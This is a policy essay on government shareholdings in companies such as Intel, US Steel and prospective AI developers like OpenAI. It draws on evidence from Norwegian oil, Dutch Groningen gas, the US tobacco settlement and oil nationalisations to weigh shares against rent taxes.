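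*Empirical Evidence on the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies* (Eller, Hartley and Medlock, 2011) measured how much revenue about 80 companies earned from their reserves and employees from 2002 to 2004, compared with the best performers. State companies again did worse on average, but differences in the companies' structure and aims explained much of the shortfall. For example, governments often make their oil companies sell fuel cheaply at home or employ more people than they need.

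Suppose two companies each produce 100 barrels of oil, and the world price is $80. The private company has 10 workers and earns $8,000, or $800 per worker. The state company has to sell 40 of its barrels at home for $20 each and employ five extra people, so it earns $5,600, or about $373 per worker. But local buyers save $2,400, and five more people have jobs.

The gap in these studies therefore comes partly from bad management and partly from governments choosing to spend money through the company. Both reduce what the treasury receives. A government that owned half of an AI developer could do the same by making the company sell its services cheaply to voters or keep an unprofitable data centre open in an important state. The cost would appear as a lower dividend, which attracts less attention than a new item in the budget.

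Private shareholders seem to limit the problem. When governments have sold part of an oil company, its performance has often improved, even where the state kept a majority. Much of the improvement came before the sale, perhaps because managers were preparing for investors' scrutiny. The size of the state's remaining holding made little difference, except to the number of workers. A public stake in OpenAI or Nvidia would leave private investors in place, so the problem would probably be smaller than it has been at wholly state-owned oil companies.

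### Separating the owner from the rule-maker

In Norway, Statoil produced oil, a ministry made policy and a separate directorate provided technical oversight. Development agencies have often recommended this division of roles, the "Norwegian model", to other countries.

In *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), Thurber, Hults and Heller compared ten oil-producing countries to test the advice. They found that separation worked where a country had both capable officials and strong political competition, as in Norway and Brazil. But it was not essential. Angola's state oil company both regulated the industry and took part in it, and the industry developed fairly well. Where few people understand the oil business, splitting them among three bodies can leave the regulator with less expertise than the company it supervises. The study warns that a system with all the power in one place may not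 survive a change of leader.

The United States has capable officials and strong political competition, so separating ownership from rule-making should help there. But it has put much of its new shareholding in a department that also sets rules. According to *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker (Hillman, 2026), the Commerce Department had announced 24 of the government's 39 investments by the end of July. The department also subsidizes chipmakers and decides which chips American companies may export.

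Even in Norway, separation was never as complete as the model suggests. Thurber and Istad describe in *Norway's Evolving Champion* how Statoil's first chief executive, the Labour politician Arve Johnsen, used his political influence to win special advantages in licensing. From 1988 his successors tried to make the company more independent so that it could compete abroad, but its leaders still knew the politicians who made policy, its strategy still favoured Norway, and some politicians still saw themselves as its masters.

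Thurber and Istad also found benefits in state ownership. Statoil could take a long view and faced few consequences for failure, so its engineers developed new technology that helped create a valuable Norwegian oil-services industry. The same freedom contributed to some large cost overruns. Thurber and Istad credit Norway's success less to how it organised the oil industry than to its experienced civil service and mature democracy, which corrected the worst mistakes. They note that Norway's main aim was to control the industry rather than maximise revenue. Senator Sanders wants similar control over AI, but a government that expects its shares to pay for large annual dividends has less room for expensive mistakes.

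### How many companies the American government owns

Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, points out that no agency publishes a list of the US government's shareholdings. On December 1, 2026, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, which it called unprecedented. Critics told CBS that the holdings could create conflicts of interest.

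Other counts differ partly because they use different definitions. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later on agreed terms, even if the government has not used them. It excludes investments by the government's development bank, because Congress expressly authorised those in 2018. Hillman includes the development bank and puts the 39 deals announced by July at $27.7 billion.

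### What Intel's board knew when it agreed

The U.S. government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. This is now its most valuable stake for which there is good evidence of the negotiations. That evidence exists because the shareholder Richard Paisner sued Intel's directors and the Commerce Department. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case in a federal court in Delaware from April 10, 2026.

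The dispute begins with the price of the government's Intel shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents that WIRED reported in November. In return for the shares, the government released $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking in the United States. Trump announced that the country had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion.

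The government got this stake for free if Intel would have received the $8.9 billion in grants anyway, in which case Intel's shareholders gave away $11 billion. If Intel would otherwise have received nothing, they gave up $11 billion to get $8.9 billion, a net loss of $2.1 billion. The government could influence whether Intel received the grants, which weakened the company's negotiating position.

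The documents suggest that officials used that influence. Earlier in August, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary given to the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but added that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes another part of the board's papers, which urged directors to consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

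The minutes record that the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later. Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The court is due to hear the case on December 10. A White House spokesman has described the administration's stakes as voluntary investments in willing companies (Scott, 2026, *Trump's $27.7 Billion Government Equity Stakes Draw Unexpected Interest From Progressive Democrats*).

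The investment has made a large paper profit. The stake was once worth $61 billion and had fallen to about $41 billion by late October, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. At $41 billion, the stake is still worth more than four times the grants the government released, or about $120 for each American. In November, after Intel's shares fell 29 percent, shareholders filed a separate lawsuit accusing the company of concealing a slowdown in the personal-computer market (Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026)).

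It is hard to say how much of the profit comes from the government's involvement, because demand for AI has raised the value of many chipmakers. Some investors may also have bought Intel because they expected Washington to find it customers, in which case part of the public's gain would come at the expense of Intel's competitors. However, two former officials who ran the CHIPS programme, Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, warned, according to Avi-Yonah, that exchanging grants for shares could put Intel at a cost disadvantage, because governments elsewhere subsidise chipmakers without taking shares. Avi-Yonah finds some of the criticism exaggerated, arguing that the chip market was never free because Taiwan's government helped to build the company that dominates it.

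### What a passive shareholder can still influence

Intel announced in 2025 that the government would be a passive owner, with no seat on its board and no special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. This prevents officials from using their votes to run the company, but it also protects the directors from other shareholders. Because the government owns 9.9 percent of the shares, opponents of the board need about 55.5 percent of the remaining shares to win a vote in which everyone takes part. If the government's shares were non-voting, they would need just over half.

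The deal also gave the government warrants to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company ceased to own at least 51 percent of its chip-manufacturing business. The government's first shares had cost $20.47 each and were worth more than four times that in late October. If Intel sold most of its factories, the government could therefore buy the extra shares for roughly a fifth of their market price, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants thus discourage a sale without officials needing a seat on the board.

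### A veto over a steel mill

The government's golden share in US Steel gives it more direct control. Trump obtained it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The Cato Institute notes that the share carries no conventional economic interest.

The administration has used the veto power that comes with its golden share in US Steel. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had reversed a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company's chief executive that the government would use its golden share to block the plan. This is the clearest known case of the administration using an ownership right to change a company's business decision.

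The intervention probably protected jobs in a town that depends on steel, and Nippon Steel had accepted the veto when it bought the company. However, the company has to pay to keep the mill running, and the public receives none of its profit. A golden share in each leading AI developer, as Avi-Yonah proposes, could let officials veto the release of a dangerous model. Depending on its terms, it could also let them veto the closure of a data centre before an election.

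### Stakes in competing companies

In May 2026 the government announced it would take stakes worth $2 billion in nine quantum-computing companies. Quantum computers do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful one could break the encryption that protects the internet. Avi-Yonah thinks the government was more interested in controlling this technology than in making a profit.

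The government spread the money among nine companies, so its investment depends less on any one of them succeeding. It also became part-owner of competing companies that may one day sell to it. If it later buys quantum computers mainly from those nine, other companies may find it harder to attract customers and investors.

Another of the administration's holdings creates a different conflict of interest. 金融界 reports that the government has a 35 percent stake in a company competing for oil business in Venezuela. American policy towards Venezuela will affect the stake's value. An AI developer's value also depends on foreign policy, since Washington decides who may buy its services and how hard to fight other countries' taxes on them.

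### Pressure on a company without any shares

Events at Nvidia in November 2026 show that a government can influence a company in which it has no stake. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after allegations about his private life raised national-security concerns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the chair then said the board did not intend to bring him back.

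On Sunday, November 22, Trump publicly called for Huang's return. Nvidia's board reinstated him unanimously the next day, after what the company described as input from senior government officials (Orton 2026, in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Officials had spent the weekend planning and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no sign that Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in reinstating him.

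The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, and the assurances may only have removed their main reason for keeping him out. But they reversed their position within days, after a president with power over their exports had told them what he wanted. He could press them without having any shareholder votes. CBS News has also reported that Trump owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares at the time. Rules for public shareholdings would not deal with that conflict of interest, because the shares were his personally.

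Trump has since suggested that the government take a stake in Nvidia. Primack cites a Semafor report in which senior White House officials said people should take Trump's comments seriously. Primack predicts that any new Nvidia directors would be even more loyal to Huang and, through him, to Trump. Many members of Congress from both parties are already frustrated with Huang and the White House, so they have reason to resist such a deal.

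Some other dangers critics describe are also still predictions. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that a president could present political pressure as stewardship of the public's investment, and that a stake might let officials obtain people's chatbot conversations or restrict what chatbots can discuss. The Intel documents describe an offer of help with customers, but they don't show that the government provided it or that any agency chose Intel's products because the state owned shares.

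### What Democrats might do with the holdings

Some Democrats want to use the holdings for their own purposes. Scott reports that Bharat Ramamurti, an economic official under President Biden, told Politico that a Democratic president would inevitably inherit them. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) describes progressives who are already considering how to use such stakes if they win the presidency in 2028. Their goals include action on climate change, better conditions for workers and more influence over technology.

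Besides the Sanders bill, there is also a proposal from Governor Gavin Newsom of California for a national fund that would give Americans a stake in the wealth of the largest AI companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of the government's deals overlook their "civic dividends", meaning benefits to democracy as well as to the treasury.

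Democrats are divided, however. *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some question how Trump negotiated the deals and which companies benefited. *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026), written after the November elections, says Democrats were gaining power to investigate the investments. Hearings could reveal whether companies other than Intel received similar warnings.

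These plans undermine the idea that public control is safe as long as the right people have it. One president could use a veto to keep a steel mill open, and the next could use it to close the mill to reduce pollution. Supporters of either president might accept this as democracy, but investors have to allow for both possibilities and may pay less for the company's shares.

### Three ways to limit political control

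A government that mainly wants money can take non-voting shares. Officials could then not elect directors or vote for decisions that serve a political campaign. The government could still use its other powers, as in the Nvidia episode, and a contract could still give it warrants or vetoes. Without votes, the state would also depend on private shareholders to restrain managers who overpaid themselves. Alternatively, it could keep its votes and avoid taking sides by casting them in the same proportions as the other shareholders.

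Another approach is to give the shares to an independent manager. Norway's Petoro manages the state's direct oil holdings to make as much money from them as possible. It doesn't make oil policy or keep the income. An American version would take the government's Intel shares away from the department that controls chip exports and subsidies. It would also have a reason to object if politicians asked a company to sacrifice profit. But Norway's energy minister exercises the state's rights as Petoro's owner. This arrangement works partly because Norwegian ministers and voters generally accept the division of roles. An American president who didn't accept it could replace the manager unless the law prevented it.

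Congress could provide that protection by creating a commission whose members the president can't dismiss over a disagreement. The commission in the Sanders bill has this protection, but its members would also have to pursue goals other than profit. The bill would therefore make it harder for a president to control the companies but give the commissioners more political control over them. A commission with purely financial goals and non-voting shares would avoid this.

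| Danger | Non-voting shares | Independent manager like Petoro | Commission in the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use votes for political goals | Removed | Reduced, if its only goal is profit | Moved from the president to the commissioners |
| One department both owns a company and regulates it | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| Officials threaten a company to obtain shares | Remains | Remains | Reduced, because the law sets the same terms for every company |
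| Other agencies favour companies the state owns | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A president presses a company using other powers | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The third danger in the table depends mainly on how the state gets its shares. A law that required every large AI company to hand over 5 percent of its shares on the same terms would leave officials with much less to bargain over, whoever managed the shares afterwards. Congress could also forbid agencies from asking for shares in return for grants, export licences or contracts.

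The last two dangers would exist even if the government owned nothing, but shares could make them worse or give officials a better excuse. To reduce them, Congress would have to limit officials' discretion over each company. For example, it could require open bidding for contracts or publish the conditions for an export licence in advance.

These limits also reduce what supporters of public shares can achieve. Non-voting shares under a manager who cares only about returns would give workers and the public no voice in how a company develops AI. The state would have only a claim on the company's profits, which it could also get through a tax.

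## Whether a financial interest weakens regulation

A government with non-voting shares in an AI company can't direct it, but still loses money when the company does. Critics of public shares expect this to make officials reluctant to impose safety rules, hold companies liable for harm or break up monopolies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) writes that a small public stake could become "political insurance" for AI companies, because giving up some equity may cost them less than strict regulation or an antitrust case. He would accept such stakes only with safeguards.

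### The size of the interest

Suppose a safety rule reduces a company's profit by $100. A state that owns 40 percent of the company loses $40, and so does a state that taxes its profit at 40 percent. If the state taxes profit at a rate t and also owns a fraction s of the company, then

treasury's loss per dollar of lost profit = t + s × (1 − t)

The American corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the Treasury already loses $21 when a tax-paying company's profit falls by $100. Owning 5 percent of the company would raise that loss to about $25, and owning half would raise it to $60.50. Under an 80 percent rent tax, the Treasury would lose $80 if the lost profit was all rent. If a financial interest weakens regulation, the problem therefore applies to a high rent tax as well as to public shareholdings.

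A financial interest can make a government's decisions better or worse. A rule that costs a company $100 ought to prevent at least $100 of harm, whoever owns the company. Officials who ignored companies' costs might impose the rule to prevent $10 of harm, and the prospect of losing $40 in public revenue could stop them. But officials who already count the company's full cost may count the $40 twice, see a cost of $140, and reject a rule that prevents $120 of harm. The risk is greatest when the harm falls on a small group of voters and the revenue benefits everyone else.

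### Why shares and taxes may still differ

Share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower profits. Suppose a new rule will reduce a company's profit by $10 billion every year, starting next year. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, the company loses $100 billion in value, and a state with a 5 percent shareholding loses $5 billion in a day. A state with a 5 percent tax on the same profit would lose $500 million a year, which is also worth $5 billion today. But newspapers are much less likely to report that loss, and most of it would come after the officials who wrote the rule had left office.

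Shares also tie the state to particular companies. The table compares three 40 percent claims in an industry with two companies, A and B.

| Effect of a government decision | Shares in A only | Shares in A and B | Tax on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses $100 | –$40 | –$40 | –$40 |
| A and B each lose $100 | –$40 | –$80 | –$80 |
| $100 of profit moves from A to B | –$40 | nothing | nothing |

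A tax on both companies therefore gives the state the same incentives as equal shares in both. The state has no reason to prefer either company, but it loses more from a rule that affects the whole industry than it would if it owned shares in A alone.

Owning shares in a company also reduces what the state gains by fining it. If the state owns 40 percent of a company and fines it $100, the state collects $100 but its shares lose about $40 in value. A profit tax usually doesn't have this effect, because American companies generally can't deduct fines from their taxable profit.

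### How regulators treat public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tests whether American regulators are easier on publicly owned facilities than on private ones that do similar work. For the Clean Air Act, it examines 3,102 power plants (11 percent government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it examines 4,277 water utilities (about 89 percent public) from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons adjust for differences such as facility size, state and the income of the surrounding county.

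| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
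| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

These differences are relative, except in the last row. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase is only about one percentage point. The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them more leniently, because the only statistically significant result on leniency is the one for fines. But when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer significant.

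They offer several explanations unrelated to profit. The manager of a public utility may need politicians to approve higher charges before paying for cleaner equipment. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can't credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

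Most of the public power plants and water utilities belonged to local governments, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules, so the regulators had little or no financial interest in the facilities. The study suggests that officials hesitate to punish other public bodies, but it doesn't show what they do when a penalty would reduce their own government's income. It also didn't examine companies with both public and private shareholders. A partly state-owned AI developer could raise its prices without asking politicians, and its customers could switch to a competitor.

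### Gas and earthquakes in Groningen

The Dutch government had a large financial interest in the Groningen gas field, which it also regulated. NAM, a joint company of Shell and ExxonMobil, began producing gas there in 1963, and the state took a 40 percent share in the partnership that ran the field. The state also taxed the profits, and from the 1970s it took most of the extra income when gas prices rose. By 2022 the field had earned about €428 billion, adjusted for inflation, of which the state received €363.7 billion, according to DutchNews' *Dutch state earned €360bn from Groningen gas production over 60 years* (2022). A 40 percent share can't explain the state receiving 85 percent of the total, so more than half of its money must have come from taxes and other payments.

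Extracting the gas caused almost 1,600 earthquakes. NAM denied any connection until 1993, when an official committee confirmed it. The earthquakes were only about three kilometres deep, and the soft soil made some of them worse. In August 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake near the village of Huizinge shook the ground as hard as a much deeper magnitude 5.8 earthquake had in the Dutch city of Roermond in 1992. By the end of 2022, residents had reported damage more than 267,000 times.

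*Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, concludes that money dominated decisions about the field and that the state and the oil companies systematically ignored residents' interests. In January 2013 the mining regulator advised the government to reduce production as quickly as was realistic. GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, had already told the economics ministry that the field could produce 20 billion cubic metres a year less without endangering supply, but civil servants did not pass this on to the minister. Production rose to 54 billion cubic metres that year, well above previous years. GasTerra's supervisory board, which included a government representative, rated the company's sales performance ten out of ten.

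For 2014, the economics minister proposed a limit of 40 billion cubic metres. The finance minister pressed for more, writing that a gradual reduction would be "an enormous loss for the budget", and the cabinet settled on 42.5 billion. Mild weather then reduced demand for gas, but the economics minister told GasTerra that the budget depended on the planned revenue, and great efforts went into finding enough buyers to reach the limit.

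The government's financial interest also affected competition policy. In 2011 the Dutch competition authority fined GasTerra more than €400 million for abusing its market power. The economics minister intervened, and the authority withdrew the fine in return for a broader set of commitments. The committee calls his intervention improper.

In 2018 the government decided to end production by 2030, and later brought that date forward. Its yearly income from natural gas had fallen from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy had improved, so the decision cost the budget much less than it would have a few years earlier. But another strong earthquake had also struck, the country's highest administrative court had twice ruled against the government's production plans, and a new minister was more willing to question old assumptions. Any of these could have contributed to the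 decision.

The finance minister's objection would have been just as strong if all the revenue had come from taxes, so Groningen is as much a warning about rent taxes as about shareholdings. Partnership seems to have added other problems, which a government can avoid if it only collects a tax. Civil servants met the oil companies regularly to discuss their joint business, and often had dinner with them the evening before. The partners kept much of their agreement secret, and the public did not see the 1963 text until 2018. Every partner wanted to maximise revenue, and the agreements set no other goal.

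Nobody can know what a Dutch government with no share of the profits would have done. Most Dutch homes used the gas for heating and cooking, and officials warned that large cuts could leave people without it in a cold winter. The committee calls this argument a "smokescreen" because officials had failed to look seriously for alternatives. Still, a government without that revenue might have been slow to shut down the country's main source of heat.

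### The states that helped Philip Morris

The American tobacco settlement of 1998 gave states a claim on cigarette companies but no shares in them. Four companies agreed to pay 46 states every year, with no end date, to settle lawsuits over the cost of smoking. The Washington State Attorney General put the payments at about $206 billion through 2025, and Philip Morris was then paying slightly more than half.

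In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the smokers would be paid if it lost again. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss a payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states in April. Attorneys general usually protect consumers from companies, but those of 37 states and territories supported Philip Morris's request over the bond. They asked the judge to set one that would protect the smokers but "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states".

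Many states had already budgeted the money, as Oklahoma's attorney general explained in the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. Governments in 17 states had also borrowed about $19 billion by selling bonds against future payments, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*. The verdict made investors reluctant to lend more. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that Virginia cancelled the sale of another $767 million of these bonds.

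The judge reduced the bond the day before the payment was due, and Philip Morris paid the states. An appeals court then ruled that the judge had to require the full amount, but the Illinois Supreme Court lowered the bond again in September. The company had to provide a $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*.

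The attorneys general said losing the settlement money would hurt programmes to prevent smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replied in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that only four states spent the minimum that federal health officials recommended on such programmes, although this usually required at most a quarter of a state's settlement money. An economist testifying for the smokers said Philip Morris could raise cigarette prices to pay for the bond. But the attorneys general also threatened to sue the company if it missed the payment, so they did not simply do what it wanted.

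The money did not determine every state's decision either. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. But California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reported that California, New York, Florida and Texas did not sign the brief.

The episode shows that a government can have a reason to protect a company from a court judgment without owning shares in it. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because the states asked for a smaller bond, not looser rules on cigarettes. The settlement also differed from an ordinary tax because more than half of the money came from one company. If Philip Morris had failed, smokers could have bought other brands, and a tax on all cigarettes would have kept raising money. A tax on AI rents might be more like the settlement,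 because Nvidia earned most of the industry's profit in late 2026. A government that relied on such a tax would have had a strong interest in protecting Nvidia.

### What this means for OpenAI's offer

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that the company was in early talks on public ownership as political pressure on it grew. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake could provide about $2.5 billion a year, a tiny part of the federal budget. Dutch gas revenue peaked in 1985 at 5 percent of the country's economy. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $1.5 trillion a year. Even the $350 billion that the Sanders bill's sponsors expect is about 1 percent of the American economy. If only the amount of money mattered, OpenAI's offer would be much less dangerous than a successful rent tax.

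But the offer could also be part of a bargain. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to public shareholdings because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. OpenAI's other shareholders would break even on giving away 5 percent of the company if those policies added about $53 billion to its $1 trillion value. An 11-percentage-point drop in the chance of a law that would halve that value would be enough. A tax that applies to every company leaves less room for such a deal, though the industry could still lobby against the tax or for looser rules.

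A stake in OpenAI alone would also make it harder to trust the government's decisions about OpenAI's competitors. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended access to both for all users (Huddleston and DeHaven). Some of those users may have switched to OpenAI. If the government had owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it could have profited from its own restriction. Anthropic would have had reason to suspect a financial motive even if officials had acted only for security reasons.

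The main argument on the other side comes from Senator Sanders, who says that with votes and board seats the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". A public director could argue for delaying a dangerous model before any regulator had heard of it. But OpenAI's offer would give the government too few votes to block anything, if it came with votes at all. The Dutch state had much more influence over gas production, and its representatives still approved of the high sales in 2013. They had no instructions to put residents' safety ahead of revenue.

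The Sanders bill gives public directors other goals, including public safety, which could make them more cautious than the Dutch representatives. Sanders and Schneier doubt that public owners behave this way in practice. They say that American public pension funds' legal duty to earn money overwhelms any intention to use their shares for the public good. The bill would free its directors from that duty, but voters would still receive smaller payments if the directors' caution reduced the companies' value. If a safety rule cut that value by $100 billion, the fund's half would lose $50 billion. Its yearly payout would eventually fall by $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American. Most people would probably accept that loss to prevent a serious disaster, but they would see the smaller payment and might never know that the rule had worked.

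### Ways to reduce the conflict

A state can depend less on any one company by spreading its investments. A fund that owned 2 percent of every company would lose only $2 if a rule cost OpenAI $100. It would also benefit financially from safe AI, since it would lose $20 if criminals used a model to steal $1,000 from other companies. However, its value would not reflect harm to people's health or homes, which was the main problem in Groningen. A large fund could also make the government reluctant to impose costs on business in general.

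Saving the revenue in a separate fund would reduce the pressure on the budget. Suppose a government receives $10 billion a year from AI companies, and a safety rule would reduce that to $8 billion. If the government spends the money as it arrives, it has to find $2 billion immediately. If it saves the money and spends 4 percent of the fund each year, it has only $80 million less to spend in the first year, and the gap widens slowly after that. The Dutch finance minister would have had much less reason to object to lower gas production in 2014 if the country had saved its gas revenue this way.

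This protection disappears if the government borrows against future revenue, as the tobacco states did. Congress would have to forbid such borrowing and decide who controls the fund. Kalash would deny control to any ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them, and would suspend or limit the fund's voting rights.

Independent regulators would help only if they had the power to act. The Dutch mining regulator could close smaller gas fields for safety reasons, but not Groningen, because the country depended on it too much. The regulator was also part of the economics ministry, whose top official assessed the regulator's head. The committee recommends giving the regulator a board of three and the right to take serious concerns directly to parliament. It also recommends letting regulators argue their case before the cabinet when an industry is too important to shut down. An American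 AI regulator could need similar rights if much of the economy came to depend on a few models.

The committee also wants the finance ministry to hold the state's shares in such partnerships while the economics ministry makes policy, a division similar to the one advisers have recommended to oil-producing states. This would clarify each ministry's role. But the finance minister pressed for more gas production in 2014, so the change might not have made residents safer. Konisky and Teodoro's results also suggest that regulators can be lenient towards public bodies at a different level of government.

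Courts were less dependent on the revenue in both Groningen and Illinois. The Dutch administrative court ordered lower gas production in 2015 after local governments and residents' groups appealed. Smokers could sue Philip Morris even though most states had an interest in its survival. Those states then tried to influence the size of the bond. In any law that created a public stake or an AI rent tax, Congress could preserve similar protection by keeping the right of people harmed by AI to sue and letting competition authorities bring cases against companies that the government partly owned. State governments could also enforce their own safety laws, provided they did not receive a share of the federal revenue.

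## Whether a stake or a tax survives changes of government

One Congress can create a public stake or a rent tax, and the next can double or abolish it. Investors who expect the state to take more later will invest less now. A new government may also give away the state's claim before the windfall arrives.

### Why a state may break its promise

A government gains by promising moderate taxes before a company invests and raising them afterwards. Osmundsen's *Time consistency in petroleum taxation*, a chapter in Daniel, Keen and McPherson's *The Taxation of Petroleum and Minerals* (2010), analyses this problem as a game between Norway and the oil companies.

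Suppose a company can spend $100 million on an oil platform that is certain to earn $200 million. The state promises to take only half of the profit. Once the platform is built, the company can't recover its $100 million by stopping, so it will keep producing as long as it receives something. The state could therefore take $180 million of the $200 million.

| Company's decision | State keeps its promise | State breaks its promise |
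|---|---|---|
| Builds the platform | State gains $50m, company gains $50m | State gains $180m, company loses $80m |
| Doesn't build | Nothing for either | Nothing for either |

The company can see that the state would rather have $180 million than $50 million, so it doesn't build and the state gets nothing. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

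The state has more reason to keep its promise if companies might build another platform every year. Breaking the promise brings in an extra $130 million now, but companies may then refuse to invest for a while, which would cost the state $50 million a year. At 10 percent interest, that loss is worth $124 million today if the boycott lasts three years and $158 million if it lasts four, so a four-year boycott would be enough to deter the state.

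A minister who expects to lose the next election may care much less about later revenue. If the minister discounts future revenue at 40 percent a year, even a permanent boycott costs only $125 million in today's money, so breaking the promise looks worthwhile.

The promise also fails if everyone knows which platform will be the last. The state has no reason to keep its word on that one, so nobody builds it. The platform before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so no platform gets built. Osmundsen points out that oil regions partly avoid this problem because new discoveries keep the end date uncertain.

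Companies also can't be sure what a new government wants. A government that cares only about revenue may keep taxes moderate for years to attract investment, then raise them when few projects remain.

### How Norway gained credibility

Some Norwegians proposed writing the oil tax into the constitution. Osmundsen doubts that this would have helped much, because parliament could amend the constitution in about four years, while an oilfield can produce for more than thirty. Norway had to rely on its reputation instead.

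Norway had a strong reason to protect that reputation, because it awarded licences gradually and largely the same companies applied each time. A harsh tax on existing fields would have reduced interest in the next ones. Osmundsen describes Norway's early practice of adjusting taxes to the oil price as an implicit promise to keep the overall burden reasonable.

The government didn't keep the promise perfectly. The tax increases of 1975 and 1980 applied to every field, but the royalty relief of 1986 applied only to fields whose development plans the government approved after the start of that year. Companies could conclude that they would share the gains with the state when prices rose but bear the losses alone when prices fell. In the early 1990s the government adopted the principle of taxing old and new fields alike.

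Making the tax more neutral also made it easier to keep stable. When oil prices fall, a tax that distorts investment stops more projects that would be worthwhile without it, so the government comes under pressure to cut the rate. A neutral tax doesn't stop those projects at any oil price, so refunding losses has a political advantage as well as an economic one.

Osmundsen warns that a reputation is easily lost, and that Norway will depend on it more as fewer new fields remain. *Norway’s fiscal stability comes under strain* (Ramsay, 2019) reports that by 2019 environmental groups were attacking parts of the tax system to reduce drilling.

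### When oil states took more

High oil prices give the state more reason to break its promise. If the oil from the platform unexpectedly became worth $400 million, the state could take $360 million by breaking its promise but only $150 million by keeping it. If later platforms were expected to earn only the usual amount, a boycott would have to last six years to deter the state.

The history of oil nationalisations fits this reasoning. In VoxEU's *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, the economists Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin summarise their study of 73 nationalisations that took place worldwide between 1960 and 2002. Most happened in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and very few in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when they faced few checks on their power. Individual countries were also more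 likely to nationalise in periods when their institutions were weaker, so lasting differences between countries can't explain the link between weak institutions and nationalisation.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, found similar effects in 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005, counting the founding of a national oil company as a nationalisation. Governments were also more likely to nationalise after others had, probably because they had less reason to fear retaliation. A sense of unfairness may matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, when prices were low, after years in which Britain had received more of the profit than Iran. Saudi Arabia, which had shared profits almost equally with the United States, waited until 1974.

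Heavy taxation did not necessarily protect companies from nationalisation. Venezuela raised its share of oil profits from about 50 percent in 1943–1958 to 94 percent in 1974, the year before it nationalised the industry, according to *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”*.

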